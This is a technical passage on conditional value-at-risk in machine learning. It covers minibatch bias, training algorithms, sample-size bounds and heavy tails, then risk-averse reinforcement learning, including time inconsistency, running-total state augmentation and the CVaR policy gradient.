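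A Wasserstein set contains the distributions within a Wasserstein distance $\varepsilon$ of the training data, including some with slightly altered inputs that never occurred in training. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the least average distance that probability must be moved to turn one into the other. If a model's loss changes by at most $K$ per unit of movement in the input, no distribution in the set can raise the expected loss by more than $K\varepsilon$. The protection therefore depends on how sensitive the model is to its inputs, which can't be computed from the ten losses of Model A and Model B. Model B's equal losses make it immune to any reweighting, but it could do badly here if a small change in an input sharply raised its loss. A Wasserstein set also needs a sensible distance between inputs, which is easier to define for house sizes than for sentences.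 Adversarial training, which fits a model to deliberately perturbed inputs, is a related form of DRO whose uncertainty set, as Royset notes, only allows the locations of the cases to shift.

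## Training on the worst losses: algorithms and the data they need

Because CVaR ranks the training examples by loss, an exact gradient step requires all $N$ training losses, which change whenever the model does. Several methods reduce the computation per step to nearly that of ERM, but their gradients are noisier or biased, or they require extra bookkeeping. All of them are still limited by the data, since only about $\alpha N$ training examples fall in the worst $\alpha$ fraction, and these provide nearly all the evidence about the model's performance there.

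### One step on a minibatch

The simplest method treats a small random batch as if it were the whole training set. With a batch of $n$ examples, each step goes as follows:

1. Draw $n$ examples at random and compute the current model's loss on each.
2. Sort the losses from worst to best.
3. Go down the list giving each example a weight of $1/(\alpha n)$ until the weights sum to 1. The last example to receive any weight may get only part of a share, and the rest get zero.
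4. Average the examples' gradients with these weights and adjust the model in the direction that lowers the average.

With $n=64$ and $\alpha=0.1$, $\alpha n$ is 6.4. The six worst examples get a weight of about 0.156 each, the seventh gets the remaining 0.0625, and the other 57 do not affect the step.

That waste makes the gradient noisier. Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020), in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, proved that the variance of this gradient is at most of order $G^2/(\alpha n)$, where $G$ is the largest possible size of one example's gradient. The corresponding bound for ERM is $G^2/n$, so a batch of 64 at $\alpha=0.1$ can be as noisy as an ERM batch of about six. Getting 64 useful gradients takes a batch of 640, but this increases computation less than tenfold because only the examples with nonzero weight need a backward pass, which computes the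 gradients.

### Small batches understate the tail

The minibatch objective is also biased. Take Model A from the first section, with nine losses of 1 and one of 11, and draw batches of five with replacement at $\alpha=0.2$. Since $\alpha n=1$, a batch's score is its largest loss, which is 11 if the hard example is in the batch and 1 if it isn't. The hard example is missing with probability $0.9^5\approx0.59$, so the expected score is

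$$1+10\,(1-0.9^5)\approx5.1$$

and the true CVaR is 6.

A batch without the hard example puts all its weight on losses of 1, and a second copy of the hard example in a batch adds no weight. Over many batches the hard example receives 41% of the weight, against 50% in the true worst case. On average, the batch CVaR never exceeds the true CVaR. No batch gives a drawn example a weight above $1/(\alpha n)$, so the weights averaged over all batches never exceed $1/\alpha$ times the original probabilities. The averaged weights are therefore one of the distributions that CVaR's cap allows, and the true CVaR is the largest expected loss over all such distributions.

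In a larger batch the share of hard examples is closer to 10%, so fewer batches run short. How quickly this helps depends on $\alpha$:

| Batch size | Expected score at α = 0.2 (true value 6) | Expected score at α = 0.1 (true value 11) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.10 | 5.10 |
| 10 | 5.58 | 7.51 |
| 100 | 6.00 | 9.81 |
| 1,000 | 6.00 | 10.62 |

At $\alpha=0.2$, a batch can hold twice the expected number of hard examples before any are left out of the average. At $\alpha=0.1$, any hard examples beyond the expected number are left out, so they can't offset the batches that have too few and give too low an estimate. The gap then shrinks only about threefold each time the batch grows tenfold, which is the worst case for bounded losses. Levy and colleagues showed that for losses between 0 and $B$ and a batch of $n$ examples, the gap is at most of order $B/\sqrt{\alpha n}$, and that losses with only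 two possible values can reach this bound. If the quantiles of the loss change smoothly, the gap shrinks much faster, in proportion to $1/n$.

The bias does harm only when it differs between models, which it usually does. For a model with a loss of 5.5 on every example, the batch estimate has no bias. This model has a lower true CVaR at $\alpha=0.2$ than Model A, but Model A scores better when the trainer compares them on batches of five.

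### Learning the threshold along with the model

For a fixed threshold $v$, Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula is a plain expectation, so there is no need to rank the losses. *A Model-Based Method for Minimizing CVaR and Beyond* (Meng and Gower, 2023) gives the resulting update for one example and a step size $\lambda$. If the example's loss is at or below $v$, the model doesn't change and $v$ falls by $\lambda$. If the loss is above $v$, the model moves by $\lambda/\alpha$ times the gradient and $v$ rises by $\lambda(1-\alpha)/\alpha$. At $\alpha=0.05$, each upward move of the threshold is 19 times as large as a downward one, so the moves balance when one loss in twenty exceeds $v$, which is when $v$ is the 95% quantile of the losses.

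This method has no batch bias, but it is hard to run. Curi, Jegelka and colleagues point out in *Adaptive Sampling for Stochastic Risk-Averse Learning* (2019) that only a fraction $\alpha$ of a random batch has a nonzero gradient and that the formula multiplies each of those gradients by $1/\alpha$. In their neural-network tests, learning rates that suited ERM usually made the calculation overflow, and the much smaller rates that prevented overflow slowed training. If the threshold $v$ starts too high, the model doesn't change at all until $v$ has come down.

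Meng and Gower attribute part of the trouble to the standard step's crude approximation of $\max(0,\ell-v)$ by a straight line, which can go negative although the function can't. Their variant, SPL+, approximates only the loss $\ell$ linearly and keeps the maximum, which leads to a partial step when the loss is close to the threshold $v$. It also uses separate step sizes for $v$ and the model's parameters, since only $v$ has the units of the loss. In tests at $\alpha=0.05$, SPL+ tolerated a far wider range of step sizes than the standard method under squared error and log-loss, but only a slightly wider range under absolute error. After careful tuning the two methods could reach similar results, so the main benefit of SPL+ is easier tuning.

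### Sampling the hard examples more often

ADA-CVaR, an algorithm by Curi and colleagues, changes how training examples are sampled. It treats CVaR's dual form as a game between the model, which lowers the loss, and a sampler, which raises it by choosing the examples. The sampler keeps a weight for each of the $N$ training examples, all equal at the start. At each step it draws an example, and the model takes an ordinary gradient step on it, with no factor of $1/\alpha$. The algorithm then multiplies that example's weight by an exponential of the ratio of its loss to its probability of being drawn. Dividing by the probability compensates for some examples being drawn rarely. A cap keeps every example's probability at or below $1/(\alpha N)$. Training therefore starts as ERM and gradually shifts towards the examples with the highest losses.

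Because the gradients keep their normal size, the algorithm trains at a normal speed. In one image-classification test, it reached 85% training accuracy after 7 passes through the data, compared with 9 for ERM and 21 for a smoothed version of the threshold method. The plain threshold method never exceeded 70%.

Comparing the two methods by accuracy slightly favours ADA-CVaR, however. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the threshold method reached the lower CVaR by predicting nearly equal probabilities for every class. A uniform forecast over ten classes has a log-loss of $\log 10\approx2.30$ on every example, so its CVaR is 2.30 at every tail fraction. A classifier that is usually right but occasionally confidently wrong can easily have a higher CVaR. The threshold method's poor accuracy may therefore come from the objective as much as from the algorithm, since emphasising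 the tail of the log-loss favours hedged forecasts, as Löhr and colleagues showed. ADA-CVaR may likewise be more accurate partly because it stops short of the CVaR minimum.

The sampler's theoretical guarantee also weakens as the dataset grows. After $T$ steps, the guaranteed gap to the best training CVaR is of order $\sqrt{N\log N/T}$ (plus any error in fitting the model to the weighted examples), so the number of steps has to grow with the dataset size $N$. Soma, Gatmiry and Jegelka (2022), in *Optimal algorithms for group distributionally robust optimization and beyond*, removed the $\log N$ with a different weight update. By their count, updating the sampler takes about $N\log N$ operations per step, against $N^3$ for Curi and colleagues' method, but their experiments cover only the version with labelled groups. Curi and colleagues found no significant difference in time per pass between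 their method and the others they tested.

### Batch and multilevel estimators

Levy and colleagues accept that the minibatch objective is biased and calculate how large a batch must be to make the bias acceptably small. Limiting the error to $\varepsilon$ in the worst case requires a batch of order $B^2/(\alpha\varepsilon^2)$, or around 4,000 examples when $\varepsilon=0.05B$ and $\alpha=0.1$.

They also give a multilevel method that matches the average gradient of such a batch using far fewer examples. To match a batch of 10,240, it computes the gradient on a batch of 10 and adds a random correction. For the correction, it picks a larger batch size: 20 with probability one half, 40 with probability one quarter, and so on up to 10,240. It computes the gradient on a batch of that size and subtracts the average of the gradients on the batch's two halves, which estimates how much the bias changes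 when the batch doubles. It then divides this difference by the probability of having picked that size. On average, the correction equals the difference between the gradients from batches of 10 and 10,240, and a step uses only 110 examples on average.

The table gives the number of gradient evaluations each method needs to reach an error of $\varepsilon$ when the loss is convex, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. Levy and colleagues compiled these figures.

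| Method | Gradient evaluations |
|---|---|
| ERM, for comparison | $1/\varepsilon^2$ |
| CVaR on the full training set at every step | $N/\varepsilon^2$ |
| CVaR with a learned threshold | $1/(\alpha^2\varepsilon^2)$ |
| CVaR with adaptive sampling | about $N/\varepsilon^2$ |
| CVaR with the multilevel estimator | $1/(\alpha\varepsilon^2)$ |

Levy and colleagues also proved that no algorithm that learns from random draws can improve on the last line by more than a logarithmic factor in the worst case. Their proof uses two distributions that differ only in how often a rare event of probability near $\alpha$ occurs, so most draws give no information about which one is being sampled. In the worst case, replacing the mean with CVaR therefore unavoidably multiplies the computation by $1/\alpha$.

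In practice the plain minibatch did better than the multilevel estimator. The researchers trained linear classifiers on features from pretrained neural networks, using two datasets. One mixed 60,000 handwritten digits from MNIST with 600 typed ones, and the other was ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes. They minimised CVaR and two chi-square objectives, one with a fixed radius and one with a penalty. To come within 2% of the best training objective, the full-batch method needed 27 to 36 times as much work as batches of 50 to 5,000 on ImageNet, and 9 to 16 times as much on the digits. With the chi-square penalty on ImageNet, the full-batch method took 180 passes through the data instead of five, and 380 minutes instead of the 16.5 that batches of 5,000 took. Batches of ten also came within 2% on ImageNet, in seven passes, but never did on the digits. The multilevel estimator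 with a starting batch of ten failed to come within 2% on either dataset, because its rare large corrections make the gradients too noisy.

The bias mattered less than the worst-case bound suggests. The minibatch objective understated the true one by about as much as the theory predicts, but the models that minimised the two were more alike than Levy and colleagues had expected. Compared with ERM, the tail objectives cut the loss on the worst subgroup of digits by 17.5% to 27%. On ImageNet they raised accuracy on the ten worst classes by about four points and lowered average accuracy by about one. The benefits appeared mainly in continuous measures such as log-loss and less in the error rate.

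These were convex problems with fixed features. The bias and variance formulas also hold for neural networks, but the guarantee of reaching the minimum does not.

### From the training set to new cases

A training set is a large batch from the population, so the same bias applies to it. Even for a model fixed in advance, the CVaR on the training examples is on average lower than the population CVaR, whereas the mean training loss on average equals the population mean.

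Random error adds to this, and the threshold formula shows how much. With $v$ fixed at the quantile, the error in CVaR is $1/\alpha$ times the error in the average of $\max(0,L-v)$. If losses lie between 0 and $B$, this quantity is nonzero in at most a fraction $\alpha$ of cases and never exceeds $B$, so its variance is at most $\alpha B^2$. Its average over $N$ examples has a standard error of at most $B\sqrt{\alpha/N}$, and dividing by $\alpha$ gives

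$$\frac{B}{\sqrt{\alpha N}}$$

This is the error one would expect from an average of $\alpha N$ losses instead of $N$.

A guarantee for training must hold for every candidate model at once, and published bounds of this kind differ in how they depend on $\alpha$. Curi and colleagues proved a bound of order $1/(\alpha\sqrt N)$ for losses between 0 and 1. Mhammedi, Guedj and Williamson proved one in 2020 of order $1/\sqrt{\alpha N}$, apart from a very slowly growing factor. The difference is large for small $\alpha$. With 10,000 examples and $\alpha=0.01$, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the first bound is 1, which is uninformative because the loss can't exceed 1, and the second is 0.1.

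The 2020 theorem is a PAC-Bayesian bound, which applies to a model drawn at random from a distribution over models and adds a penalty for how far training has moved this distribution from one fixed beforehand. *PAC-Bayesian Bounds on Constrained f-Entropic Risk Measures* (Atbir, Cherfaoui and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach from single examples to subgroups. The adversary reweights whole groups and can give no group more than $1/\alpha$ times its reference weight. The paper's bounds hold for the single model the user draws, which makes them computable, and a trainer can minimise them directly.

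The amount of data the bound needs depends on the reference weights, because its error term contains the average of one over the group size under those weights. For example, suppose one group has 9,900 examples and another has 100. If the reference weights match the groups' sizes, that average is 1/5,000, but at $\alpha=0.1$ the small group's weight can rise only from 1% to 10%. If the reference weights are equal, the small group can get all the weight, but the average rises to about 1/198 because the bound then relies more on that group's 100 examples.

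### Heavy tails and the single observation

Many losses have no upper limit. Squared error grows without bound as predictions go wrong, and log-loss does so as the probability of the true answer approaches zero. Mulumudi, Aminian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk*, assume only that the average of $L^{1+\lambda}$ is at most some constant $M$, for a $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. At $\lambda=1$ the variance is finite. Below that it may be infinite, and the closer $\lambda$ is to 0, the heavier the tail can be. Their bound on the excess CVaR of the trained model is, up to logarithms and a factor for the richness of the model class,

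$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\,M^{1/(1+\lambda)}\,n^{-\lambda/(1+\lambda)}$$

where $n$ is now the size of the training set. They also prove a lower bound of the same order, so without stronger assumptions no method can do better.

The factor is $1/\alpha$ here and $1/\sqrt\alpha$ for bounded losses because of the variance in the derivation above. When losses have a ceiling, the variance of $\max(0,L-v)$ shrinks along with $\alpha$ and cancels part of the division. With heavy tails a few enormous losses can keep the error just as large however thin the tail is. The consequences for the sample size are severe:

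| Losses | Error | Data needed to halve the error | Data needed to halve α at the same error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded | $1/\sqrt{\alpha n}$ | 4 times | 2 times |
| Finite variance, λ = 1 | $1/(\alpha n^{1/2})$ | 4 times | 4 times |
| Heavy tail, λ = 0.5 | $1/(\alpha n^{1/3})$ | 8 times | 8 times |
| Heavier tail, λ = 0.25 | $1/(\alpha n^{1/5})$ | 32 times | 32 times |

Heavy tails can also make the choice of model unstable. Mulumudi and colleagues construct a distribution and two models, one of which has strictly lower true CVaR. They show that, with probability at least of order $n^{-\lambda}/(\log n)^2$, adding or removing a single observation changes which model has the lower training CVaR. For $\lambda=0.5$ and 10,000 examples, this lower bound is about one in 8,500, times an unspecified constant. The models' losses in the construction also change with $n$. The result rules out a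 general guarantee of stability but does not show that such reversals are common.

ERM is also vulnerable to this, although Mulumudi and colleagues use it as a contrast. Suppose one model's loss exceeds $z$ with probability about $z^{-p}$, where $p=1+\lambda$, and a second model has a constant loss $\Delta$ above the first model's mean. A single loss above roughly $n\Delta$ reverses their ranking, and the probability of such a loss is about $n(n\Delta)^{-p}$, which is also of order $n^{-\lambda}$. CVaR makes the problem worse because one observation in the tail has weight $1/(\alpha n)$ instead of $1/n$, so a loss above about $\alpha n\Delta$ is enough. For the same gap $\Delta$, a reversal is $\alpha^{-p}$ times as likely, or about 32 times at $\alpha=0.1$ and $p=1.5$.

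A second kind of fragility is that a tiny change in the data can move the threshold a long way if few losses lie near the quantile. Model A at $\alpha=0.1$ has no losses between 1 and 11, so its quantile jumps from 1 to 11 when the share of hard cases rises from 10% to 10.1%. Such changes barely affect CVaR itself, but the threshold determines which examples supply the gradients. Mulumudi and colleagues show that the trained model can become very sensitive to contamination when almost no losses lie near the threshold.

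Mulumudi and colleagues address this by combining two older techniques, truncation and median of means. Truncation replaces every value above a cap with the cap. Median of means splits the data into blocks, averages within each block and takes the median of the averages, so a few extreme observations affect only a few blocks and barely move the median. The method applies both to the threshold formula and minimises over the model and $v$ together. Even if someone has corrupted a fraction $\epsilon$ of the data, the error keeps the best possible rate in $n$, apart from an added term proportional to $\epsilon^{\lambda/(1+\lambda)}/\alpha$.

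The cap on losses can grow with the sample, so it need not remove the large losses that CVaR is meant to measure. For the truncated estimator without blocks, the cap is $(Mn)^{1/(1+\lambda)}$. Model A's average squared loss is 13, so with $\lambda=1$ and 10,000 examples the cap would be about 360, far above its worst loss of 11. The version with medians is hard to compute because it requires searching a fine grid of candidate models, which is feasible only when the model has very few parameters. Mulumudi and colleagues say that it can't be implemented directly in high dimensions.

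### Choosing α for a given sample size

Users can choose $\alpha$ based on how cautious they want to be or how much they expect the data to change, but the sample size limits how small it can usefully be. For losses between 0 and 1, estimating the CVaR of one fixed model with a standard error of 0.05 takes at most about $400/\alpha$ examples, which is 4,000 at $\alpha=0.1$ and 40,000 at $\alpha=0.01$. Choosing among many models requires more examples, and heavy-tailed losses require still more.

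The same arithmetic applies to held-out data. Comparing two models by CVaR at $\alpha=0.01$ on 1,000 validation examples means comparing averages of ten losses each. A simple check is to remove each model's largest loss and compare again. If the ranking changes, there are too few data for that $\alpha$.

A trainer can't choose $\alpha$ by trying several values and keeping the one with the lowest CVaR. CVaR never decreases as $\alpha$ shrinks, so $\alpha=1$ always gives the lowest value. Atbir and colleagues saw this problem with their bounds on four datasets with very unequal classes. The largest $\alpha$ gave the tightest guarantee, but a different $\alpha$ often gave the best F-score, a measure of accuracy that penalises neglect of a rare class. The trainer has to choose a separate criterion first, such as the loss on a particular kind of case, and compare values of $\alpha$ by that.

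When the preferred $\alpha$ leaves too few tail examples, a trainer can raise it or mix CVaR with the mean. Meng and Gower suggest the mixture as a way to trade average performance against heavy tails, and it also lets every example contribute to the gradient. Neither remedy makes a difference if a large network fits its training data perfectly because, as Curi and colleagues observe, the mean and the CVaR of the training losses are then both zero for every $\alpha$.

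With $N$ training examples, lowering $\alpha$ below $1/N$ does not change the objective, because the training CVaR is already the largest training loss. For example, $\alpha=0.001$ and $\alpha=0.0001$ give the same objective when $N=1{,}000$.

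## Risk-averse policies: optimising the worst returns

Each training example so far has contributed a single loss. A policy makes a series of decisions, and its user usually cares about the return, which is the total reward over a run. Reinforcement learning, which trains a policy by trial and error, normally maximises the expected return. Maximising a tail average instead gives up some return on ordinary runs to improve the worst ones. Unlike with single losses, the best policy may then need to remember how the run has gone so far, and training can stall because it learns only from the worst runs.

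### When the expected return is the right target

The expected return, like the expected loss, is a sensible target when many independent results add up and an extra point is worth the same whatever the total. The usual argument for this target relies on repeated decisions and the law of large numbers (*Long-run arguments for maximizing expected utility*), so it does not cover a decision made once or a run that can end in ruin.

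*Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses one point per time step. A direct route takes 10 steps but has a 1% risk per trip that someone in a crowd destroys the robot for good. A safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route averages about 89 points per trip and the safe one 80, but a robot that always takes the direct route will almost certainly be destroyed eventually.

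The mistake here was to maximise the expected return of a single trip. Over 100 trips the expected total is about 5,650 points for the direct route and 8,000 for the safe one, and the safe route is ahead from the 23rd trip onwards. A designer who maximises the expected return over the robot's working life correctly chooses the safe route without any risk measure.

Their other example is harder to repair. A player starts with 100 and stakes a fraction of the total on each toss of a fair coin, winning 50% of the stake on heads and losing 40% on tails. Staking everything raises the expected total by 5% per round, which is the most any fraction achieves. But one head and one tail multiply the total by $1.5\times0.6=0.9$, so a typical player loses about 5% per round. Expected and typical results after 100 rounds are far apart:

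| Fraction staked | Expected total | Median total | Chance of finishing above 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 13,150 | 0.52 | 14% |
| 25% | 346 | 186 | 69% |

The rounds are independent, but the gains multiply, so the law of large numbers applies to the logarithm of the total, not to the total itself. Baumann and colleagues call such rewards non-ergodic, meaning that the average over many players at one moment differs from the average of one player over a long time. They report that PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, also learned policies that lost money in this game. When rewards are ergodic, maximising the expected value at each step also maximises the long-run growth of any single run, according to *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments* (2023).

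### Expected utility and the objection from reward design

Staking 25% maximises the expected logarithm of the total. This is still an average, but of utility, a number for how much each outcome is worth. The logarithm is concave, meaning that each extra point adds less utility than the one before, so the player avoids large stakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* divides expected utility theory into a utility function, a probability function and an aggregation norm, the rule that an option is worth its expected utility. A risk measure such as CVaR leaves the outcomes as they are and replaces the aggregation norm.

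Expected utility gives an outcome the same value whatever else might have happened, whereas under CVaR an outcome's weight depends on how it ranks among the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists two kinds of argument for expected utility, long-run arguments and representation theorems. The theorems show that anyone whose preferences obey certain axioms acts as if maximising the expectation of some utility. CVaR violates one of the usual axioms, independence, which requires that mixing two options with the same third option never reverse the order of preference between them.

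Risk-averse reinforcement learning may therefore be unnecessary when the ruinous event, such as a crash, is visible in the state. The designer can give a crash a reward of minus one million and maximise the mean as usual. This is a good solution, and often the simplest.

Standard rewards depend only on the current state and action, so they fail when the harm lies in the total return. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that no such reward can reproduce the ranking of policies by a concave utility of the return, or by any other increasing nonlinear function of it. Under a concave utility, a point earned late in a good run adds less utility than one earned late in a bad run, and a reward that ignores the running total cannot reflect that difference.

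Their result concerns the ranking of all policies. They also show that, for any deterministic policy that does not change over time, some reward makes that policy optimal. But the designer would need to know the desired policy beforehand, and training in complex environments rarely reaches the optimum, so the order of the imperfect policies matters too. Adding the running total to the state removes the limitation. In the coin game, a reward equal to the change in the logarithm of the total works.

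### Planning from the start and judging afresh

The static CVaR of a policy is the CVaR of its whole return $R$, assessed once, before the run begins. For returns the bad tail is the low one, so the threshold formula changes sign:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R)=\max_b\Big\{b-\frac1\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,b-R)\big]\Big\}$$

Since $\max(0,b-R)=b-\min(R,b)$, a policy that is best for a fixed threshold $b$ maximises $\mathbb{E}[\min(R,b)]$, the expected return when returns are capped at $b$. A CVaR-optimal policy therefore also maximises an expected concave utility. The defenders of reward design are right to that extent, but the correct $b$ is the $\alpha$-quantile of the optimal policy's return, which is unknown until the problem is solved.

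A two-step example shows what is unusual about this objective. Step one gives a reward of 0 or 10 with equal probability. At step two, the policy chooses between a certain reward of +1 and a gamble that gives +4 or −1 with equal probability. With $\alpha=0.5$, the score is the average of the worse half of the returns.

For a plan made at the start, the worse half consists of the runs in which step one paid 0. In those runs the gamble averages 1.5 and the safe choice pays 1, so the best plan is to gamble after a 0. But if the policy applies CVaR at $\alpha=0.5$ afresh once step one has paid 0, the worse half of the gamble is −1, so the safe +1 is better. The same criterion therefore selects a different action midway than it did at the start. This is time inconsistency, and it violates the independence axiom, because CVaR ranks the safe choice above the gamble on its own but below it once both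 are mixed with an equal chance of a large prize.

The worst-case form of CVaR explains the reversal. At $\alpha=0.5$, an adversary may at most double the probability of any run. Doubling the chance of a 0 at step one makes the 0 certain and uses up this allowance, so the coin at step two stays fair. Applying CVaR again at step two gives the adversary a new allowance. Over ten steps at $\alpha=0.5$, the probability of a run could rise by a factor of up to 1,024 instead of 2, which is why policies that apply a risk measure at every step are often far too cautious.

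Algorithms that choose the action with the best CVaR at each step make this mistake. *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization* (2024) cites counterexamples in which this rule reaches neither the best static CVaR nor the best dynamic CVaR, which applies the measure again at every step. Moghimi and Ku (2025), in *Beyond CVaR*, compared the rule with methods for static CVaR in a simulated trading task. On CVaR at $\alpha=0.5$, the per-step rule scored 0.14 and their static method scored 0.27. At $\alpha=0.2$, the rule scored −0.17 and the static method −0.21, so the rule did no worse on the tail, though its average return was lower (0.40 against 0.56).

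Entropic risk avoids the problem. Its exponential turns the rewards already collected, $x$, into a factor common to all later rewards $Y$, $e^{-t(x+Y)}=e^{-tx}e^{-tY}$, so they do not affect which of two later options is better. If later rewards are not discounted, a policy can therefore minimise the entropic risk of its total reward one step at a time. However, entropic risk is sensitive to units, as described earlier.

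### Adding the running total to the state

In the example, a policy without memory can still do well, because gambling every time also scores 1.5. After a 10, both outcomes of the gamble lie outside the worse half anyway. If the prize at step one is 3 instead of 10, the policy has to know what happened:

| Choice at step two | CVaR with a prize of 10 | CVaR with a prize of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Always take the safe +1 | 1 | 1 |
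| Always gamble | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Gamble only after a 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Gamble only after the prize | 1 | 1 |

Randomising does not help a memoryless policy. If it gambles with probability $p$ regardless of the outcome of step one, its CVaR with a prize of 3 is $1-p/2$, which is highest at $p=0$.

The remedy, proposed by Bäuerle and Ott in 2011, is to add the running total to the state. For a fixed $b$, the policy then depends only on the original state and the amount still needed to reach $b$, and it can be computed backwards from the last step as in ordinary planning. With a prize of 3 and $b=4$, the policy needs 4 more points after a 0. The safe choice leaves it 3 short, and the gamble leaves it 0 or 5 short, 2.5 on average, so it gambles. After a 3 it needs only 1 more, which the safe choice supplies. The expected shortfall is 1.25 and the score is $4-2\times1.25=1.5$. Repeating the calculation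 with every possible return as the threshold gives no higher score. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) states the general result that a deterministic policy on the enlarged state attains the optimal static CVaR, and randomisation cannot improve on it.

The enlarged state increases the amount of data needed because the policy has to learn what to do at each value of the running total, which can vary over a wide range. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026) reduces this need by reusing data. The rewards in a recorded run do not depend on the running total's starting value, so the algorithm replays each run as if it had started from many different values.

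### Why one policy cannot serve every risk level

In 2015 Chow and colleagues proposed tracking the current risk level instead of the total. The appeal is that a risk level always lies between 0 and 1, and that one policy might serve every starting $\alpha$. The method uses a decomposition of CVaR that follows from its worst-case form:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R)=\min_{\xi}\sum_{s'}P(s')\,\xi(s')\,\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha\xi(s')}(R\mid s')$$

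Here $s'$ is the next state, and the factors $\xi(s')$ lie between 0 and $1/\alpha$ and average 1. In the two-step example, $\xi = 2$ after a 0 and $\xi = 0$ after the prize. After a 0, the risk level therefore rises from 0.5 to 1, and the policy should maximise the plain mean. After the prize, the risk level falls to 0.

The decomposition is correct for a fixed policy that ignores the risk level. Hau and colleagues (2023) found cases in which optimising with it returns the wrong policy, and Godbout and Durand (2025) explain why in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*. When actions depend on the tracked risk level, the adversary in the calculation cannot change the level without also changing the policy's action. In one case, at $\alpha=0.5$, the policy's action at a certain state depends on whether the level there is above 0.5. The calculation settles on a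 level of 0.5 and evaluates the action taken at that level. The true worst case puts all the probability on the runs through that state, which corresponds to a level of 1. Because the policy would act differently at that level, the calculation never combines a level of 1 with the action taken at 0.5, and so it overstates the policy's CVaR. Godbout and Durand prove that the computed value is never below the true one.

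Godbout and Durand also prove that, in general, no single policy is optimal for all starting levels. In the same problem, three actions are possible at that state. The best is $a_2$ for a starting $\alpha$ below 0.375, $a_3$ from there to 0.6875, and $a_1$ above that. The tracked level on reaching the state is 0.5 whether $\alpha$ starts at 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, so a policy that sees only the state and the level cannot take the best action in all three cases, whatever algorithm trains it. They recommend training a separate policy for each risk level of interest, as the running-total method already does.

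### The gradient of the worst returns

Neither kind of enlarged state is easy to use in large problems, so most practical methods adjust the parameters $\theta$ of a policy directly. Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2014), in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling*, derived the gradient they need. Let $f_\theta$ be the density of the return and $q$ its $\alpha$-quantile, and assume that returns are continuous and bounded. By definition,

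$$\int_{-\infty}^{q}f_\theta(r)\,dr=\alpha,\qquad \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\frac1\alpha\int_{-\infty}^{q}r\,f_\theta(r)\,dr$$

Changing $\theta$ changes both the density and the quantile. Differentiating the two equations gives

$$0=\int_{-\infty}^{q}\nabla f_\theta\,dr+f_\theta(q)\,\nabla q,\qquad \nabla\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\frac1\alpha\Big[\int_{-\infty}^{q}r\,\nabla f_\theta\,dr+q\,f_\theta(q)\,\nabla q\Big]$$

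The first equation replaces $f_\theta(q)\nabla q$ in the second. Since $\nabla f_\theta=f_\theta\nabla\log f_\theta$, the result is an average over the worst runs:

$$\nabla\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\mathbb{E}\big[(R-q)\,\nabla\log f_\theta(R)\;\big|\;R\le q\big]$$

Tamar and colleagues prove a version for whole runs, which replaces $\nabla\log f_\theta(R)$ with the sum of $\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$ over the steps, where $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ is the probability that the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$. The environment's probabilities drop out because they do not depend on $\theta$. In practice, the trainer runs the policy $N$ times, keeps the $\alpha N$ runs with the lowest returns, and weights each by how far its return falls below the quantile.

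In ordinary policy gradients, the trainer can subtract any constant from the return without changing the average gradient. When optimising the worst returns, the constant has to be the quantile. If all returns were positive and the trainer subtracted nothing, every step would make the actions in the worst runs more likely. With the quantile subtracted, no run has a positive weight, so the policy learns only by making the actions in bad runs less likely.

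Tamar and colleagues tested the method on Tetris, scoring 1, 4, 8 or 16 points for clearing one, two, three or four lines at once. Training at $\alpha=0.05$ gave a lower average score but a higher CVaR than a standard policy gradient. The learned policy avoided deep wells, narrow gaps that score highly when a long piece fills them but raise the stack until then. At $\alpha=0.01$, sampling bad games more often and reweighting them to compensate made training converge more than twice as fast.

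### Blindness to success

Discarding a fraction $1-\alpha$ of the runs makes the method slow. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) describes a worse fault, called blindness to success. Most runs fail early in training, and if the worst $\alpha$ fraction never includes the successful ones, the policy learns nothing from them.

In the extreme case, the tail is flat, meaning that a fraction $\beta>\alpha$ of the runs all end with the same lowest return. The quantile then equals that return, every weight $R-q$ is zero, and the policy stops changing. Greenberg and colleagues prove that, with $N$ runs per training step, the probability of escaping within $n$ steps is at most $n\,e^{-2N(\beta-\alpha)^2}$. For $\alpha=0.05$, $\beta=0.25$ and $N=400$, this bound is below one in ten million even after a million steps. A larger batch makes escape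 less likely, because the estimated quantile is then less likely to exceed the lowest return.

They built the Guarded Maze to show this. Reaching the target earns 16 points, and each step loses one point, up to a total of 32. The short path passes through a zone where a guard is present in 20% of runs and deducts 32 points on average. The short path has the best mean return, and the long path has the best CVaR at $\alpha=0.05$. During training with the standard CVaR gradient, up to half the runs in a batch took the long path, but none of them ever appeared in the bottom 5%. In most training steps, every run in the bottom 5% had reached neither the guard nor the target and had returned exactly −32.

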